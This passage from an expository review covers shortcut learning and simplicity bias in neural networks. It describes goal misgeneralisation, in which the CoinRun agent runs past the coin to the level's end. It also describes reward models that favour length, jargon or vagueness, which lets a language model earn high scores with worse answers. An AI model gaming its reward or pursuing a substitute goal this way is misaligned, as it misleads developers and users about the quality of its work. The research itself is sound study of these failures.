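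Lifu Tu and colleagues reported in 2020 that pretraining made models more robust to such cues mainly by helping them learn from the few counterexamples in the fine-tuning data. When counterexamples were scarce, pretrained models did as badly as models trained from scratch. Some of the domino experiments also suggested that a few conflicting examples matter.

*Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?* (Yu Yuan and colleagues, 2024) found that larger language models were more likely than smaller ones to use shortcuts when they answered directly, and that asking for step-by-step reasoning reduced shortcut use. Newer models have since replaced the ones tested, so these results do not measure current systems.

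An experimenter can separate the effects of pretraining and fine-tuning by testing the same model on conflicting examples before and after fine-tuning. Şirin and colleagues isolated the effect of pretraining in image models by fitting linear probes to pretrained networks. On pictures of ground surfaces, removing low frequencies raised the accuracy of the 86-million-parameter DINOv2 by up to 1.5%. Removing the first few did not change the accuracy of DINOv3, which has 840 million parameters. The two models may differ in more than size, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of scale. Removing low frequencies sharply reduced the accuracy of CLIP, which learned to match pictures with captions.

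Specialised pretraining did not always help either. On the tissue images, the small network trained from scratch reached 84%. Hibou-L, a 300-million-parameter model pretrained for pathology, reached 90%, but CONCH, a pathology model of similar size that also learned from text, reached only 82%.

Fine-tuning can also change which of two models has the stronger preference. Chang, Wang and Sun (2025), in *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks*, measured how strongly the outputs of CLIP models responded to different frequencies. Before fine-tuning, the version built on ResNet-101 responded slightly less to high frequencies than the one built on ResNet-50. After fine-tuning on CIFAR-10, it responded more than three times as strongly as the ResNet-50 version. Testing only the pretrained models would therefore have given the wrong order for the fine-tuned ones.

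Yunis tried to make small language models learn different features, but measured how well the models predicted new text, not whether they relied on a known shortcut. The experiments therefore do not settle whether the result holds for text.

### The agent that ran past the coin

In reinforcement learning, a network, called an agent, chooses actions and learns from rewards instead of labels. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game with computer-generated levels. The agent starts on the left, has to avoid enemies and obstacles, and receives a reward only for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent usually ran past it to the end of the level.

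They call this goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its skills under new conditions but acts as though it had a different goal. The agent could still jump over obstacles and avoid enemies, but it had learned behaviour that amounted to "move right", which had earned the same reward as "get the coin" in every training level.

As in MNIST-CIFAR, two features always occurred together in training. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, just as the class of the digit always matched the class of the photograph. Moving the coin breaks this link, as shuffling the digits or the photographs does in MNIST-CIFAR. Like randomised accuracy, the number of coins collected needs a baseline because some successes happen by chance, and an agent that ignores coins will sometimes run into one. *CoinRun: Solving Goal Misgeneralisation* (2023) reports that an agent trained on 100,000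 levels got the coin in 59.13% of test levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The paper suggests that the trained agent may have done slightly better only because it was better at avoiding monsters, lava and dead ends.

The similarity does not extend to the claim about simplicity, because nobody measured the complexity of either rule in CoinRun. "Move right" may be easier because it does not require recognising a coin, but it also gives the agent something useful to do at every step. Langosco and colleagues list both simpler features and more frequent feedback as reasons an agent might learn a substitute goal. Training also differs because the agent's actions affect what it sees next, while an image classifier's answers do not change its training images.

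Another difference is that the agent's two parts, an actor that chooses actions and a critic that estimates how much reward will follow, learned different substitutes. The critic gave high values to the end of the level, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. When the researchers made the end wall permeable, the critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, but the actor went through it in all 114 cases. The actor's behaviour fits "move right" and the critic's estimates fit "reach the wall", so no single feature describes what the whole agent had learned.

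Conflicting examples helped here too. Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that varying the coin's position within the rightmost 20% of each training level, near the end, was enough for an agent to find it anywhere.

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, analysed how rare such conflicts can be before training fails to correct the goal. Suppose the total reward in a level lies between 0 and 1, and a fraction $\alpha$ of the training levels distinguish the true goal from the substitute. An agent that pursues the substitute perfectly then loses at most $\alpha$ on average:

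$$\text{average loss of reward}\le\alpha$$

If training accepts any agent within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible average, it can accept this one whenever $\alpha\le\varepsilon$. If coins are placed randomly in 2% of levels, and an agent that ignores them still succeeds by accident in 55.50% of those, it loses only about 0.9% of the reward. Under the theorem, training could stop at such an agent, but Langosco and colleagues' result shows that it can go further.

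Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose training on the levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible score. An agent that ignores the coin then meets many levels in which the coin is somewhere else. They prove that approximately solving this training problem prevents goal misgeneralisation, and in their experiments current versions of the method were more robust than ordinary training, though not in every case. The method requires levels where the goals conflict and a correct reward in those levels, because it could not find the intended goal if every level rewarded both equally.

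### Old goals and superficial rewards

The choice between two features can also depend on earlier training. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to find objects in mazes. The objects came in three colours and four shapes, and most agents trained on one object and then another. The researchers placed each agent in mazes containing two objects, using 276 different pairs, and recorded which object it reached first.

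A single preference score per object predicted the more frequent choice in 89.73% of pairs not used to fit the scores, so the agents' preferences were fairly consistent. Shape usually mattered more than colour, but neither is always the easier feature. In an earlier maze experiment by Langosco and colleagues, colour mattered more: an agent trained to find a yellow line went to a yellow gem instead of a red line 89% of the time.

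Preferences from the first stage also persisted through the second. When the two goals shared a feature, the agents valued that feature more and learned to value the new one much less than they would have without the overlap. For example, an agent that already seeks crosses can find a red cross without caring about red. Brown and Young point out that this fits gradient starvation. This result also means that fine-tuning can leave an old preference in place if acting on it still earns the reward.

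A related problem occurs in reward models, which are networks that learn from people's comparisons of answers and then score new answers, so that developers can train a language model to earn high scores. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj et al., 2025) tested models of human preference on pairs of answers in which one had an exaggerated superficial property, such as length, jargon or vagueness. The models chose the exaggerated answer in more than 60% of cases, and their choices often differed from people's.

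Length is easy to detect and often accompanies a fuller answer, so this looks like reliance on a simple feature. But length is an imperfect guide to quality, and a rate of just over 60% is far from sole reliance. The larger danger is that a language model trained on the scores can produce longer or vaguer answers than any in the comparison data, creating cases where length and quality disagree. A small error in the reward model may then matter more than it would in an ordinary classifier.

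If a reward model overvalues length, a language model can earn high scores by giving longer but worse answers. This failure differs from the one in CoinRun, where the reward was correct, but the agent missed the coin and earned little when conditions changed.

### When a preference for simplicity helps

Judging simplicity bias requires weighing its benefits as well as its costs. In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) varied the bias by letting an algorithm design the activation function. The algorithm repeatedly trained a network with an activation function, measured the network's accuracy on separate data and adjusted the function's shape. They then trained new networks with the final function, without changing it further.

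To measure the complexity of a trained network $f$, they moved in a straight line from one training example to another and added up the changes in its output:

$$\text{complexity}=\mathbb{E}\int_{x_1}^{x_2}|f'(x)|\,dx$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over pairs of examples $x_1$ and $x_2$. An output that rises steadily from 0 to 1 has a complexity of 1, and one that rises to 1, falls to 0 and rises again has a complexity of 3.

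The designed activation functions gave almost no improvement over ReLU on four standard image classification datasets, including MNIST and CIFAR-10. A search that started from ReLU ended at a smooth version of it, much like one already in common use. Teney and colleagues conclude that the usual simplicity bias suits image classification very well, perhaps because researchers developed these networks on such tasks.

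The result was different when the network had to output the class of the same pictures as a number, such as 7 for a seven. Accuracy rose from 42.9% with ReLU to 54.1% with a designed activation function on house numbers, and from 16.1% to 22.6% on CIFAR-10. The more accurate networks computed more complex functions. A numerical output may require abrupt changes, because classes with neighbouring numbers need not look alike.

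More complexity also often helped on tables of data. Across 16 datasets, ordinary ReLU networks generally did worse than boosted decision trees, which combine many yes-or-no rules. Networks with designed activation functions matched the trees, and using a separate function for each input column worked better still. The best level of complexity varied between tables, and ReLU already did well on some. On arithmetic with remainders, where answers repeat in cycles, networks with a designed function generalised about ten times sooner.

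Teney and colleagues also tested joined MNIST and CIFAR-10 images, this time with ten classes. With ReLU, the network relied on the digit, and its accuracy from the photograph alone was at chance. An activation function designed to favour the photograph made the network use it more, but accuracy stayed below that of a network trained on data where only the photograph was informative. With enough further training, the network relied mainly on the digit again. Which feature a network uses therefore depends on both its design and the course of its training. The search for the activation function also required validation images in which the photograph matched the label and the digit was random, so someone had to decide beforehand that the network should use the photograph.

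Chang and colleagues examined larger models, using CLIP. They measured simplicity bias as the sensitivity of the output to low frequencies divided by its sensitivity to high ones. To strengthen the bias, they smoothed the activation functions in ResNets or scaled down the signals between layers in a vision transformer. These are some of their results after fine-tuning, except for the tissue row, where the model had no training on the task:

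| Task | Model | Original | Stronger simplicity bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| New pictures of the CIFAR-10 classes | ResNet-50 | 90.20% | 92.30% |
| Wild animals under new conditions, F1 score | ResNet-101 | 27.47 | 30.93 |
| Tissue images from PatchCamelyon | ResNet-101 | 56.1% | 61.5% |
| Adversarial attack with the PGD method | ResNet-50 | 41.21% | 26.59% |
| Adversarial attack with the PGD method | Vision transformer | 21.72% | 17.33% |

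The F1 score combines how many animals the model finds with how often its labels are right. A moderately stronger bias helped ResNet-101 on the animal pictures, but with the same setting ResNet-50's score rose only under familiar conditions, from 42.47 to 46.20, and fell slightly under new ones. The transformer's average on these pictures was highest when its bias was weaker than in the original model. The best setting therefore varied by task and network.

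The results for adversarial attacks partly support Shah and colleagues' warning that simplicity bias makes networks easier to fool. Weakening the transformer's bias raised its accuracy under the PGD attack to 32.54%. But PGD uses gradients to find input changes that cause errors, and accuracy may have risen only because a less smooth network's gradients are less useful to the attack. Under Pixle, which does not use gradients, weakening the bias lowered accuracy from 92.59% to 90.57%.

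The gain on PatchCamelyon does not necessarily contradict the tissue experiments of Şirin and colleagues, in which removing low frequencies helped, because the models were trained differently. CLIP was not fine-tuned on the tissue images, so it had to use what it had learned from general pictures and captions, while Şirin and colleagues' ResNet-50 could learn the fine patterns of tissue from scratch. The feature that transfers best from pretraining is not necessarily the best one to learn when training data are available.

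### Measurements that would decide

Some researchers consider simplicity bias a major cause of shortcut learning in practice, while others think it usually helps and does harm mainly on tasks that need complex functions. The studies above do not settle this disagreement, because they rarely use a single dataset to measure a natural shortcut's complexity, its reliability and the effect of weakening the bias. For example, Chang and colleagues' new CIFAR-10 images contain no identified shortcut, so better accuracy on them does not show whether a model stopped using one.

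A decisive study would start with natural datasets in which people had labelled both the core feature and the suspected shortcut. For each feature, researchers would train networks on data where only that feature predicted the label. They would estimate the feature's complexity from the number of examples a network needed, as in the compression account. They would also count how often the two features conflicted in the original training set and compare how well each predicted the label.

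To test whether simplicity bias is a major cause of shortcut learning, researchers could train networks with weaker and stronger biases, without choosing the settings on examples where the shortcut fails. If it is a major cause, weakening the bias should improve accuracy on examples where the shortcut and the core feature conflict, and the improvement should be largest when the shortcut is much simpler than the core feature. If accuracy on those examples depends mainly on how often conflicts occur in training, or falls along with ordinary accuracy when the bias is weaker, collecting more conflicting examples would be a better remedy than changing the bias.
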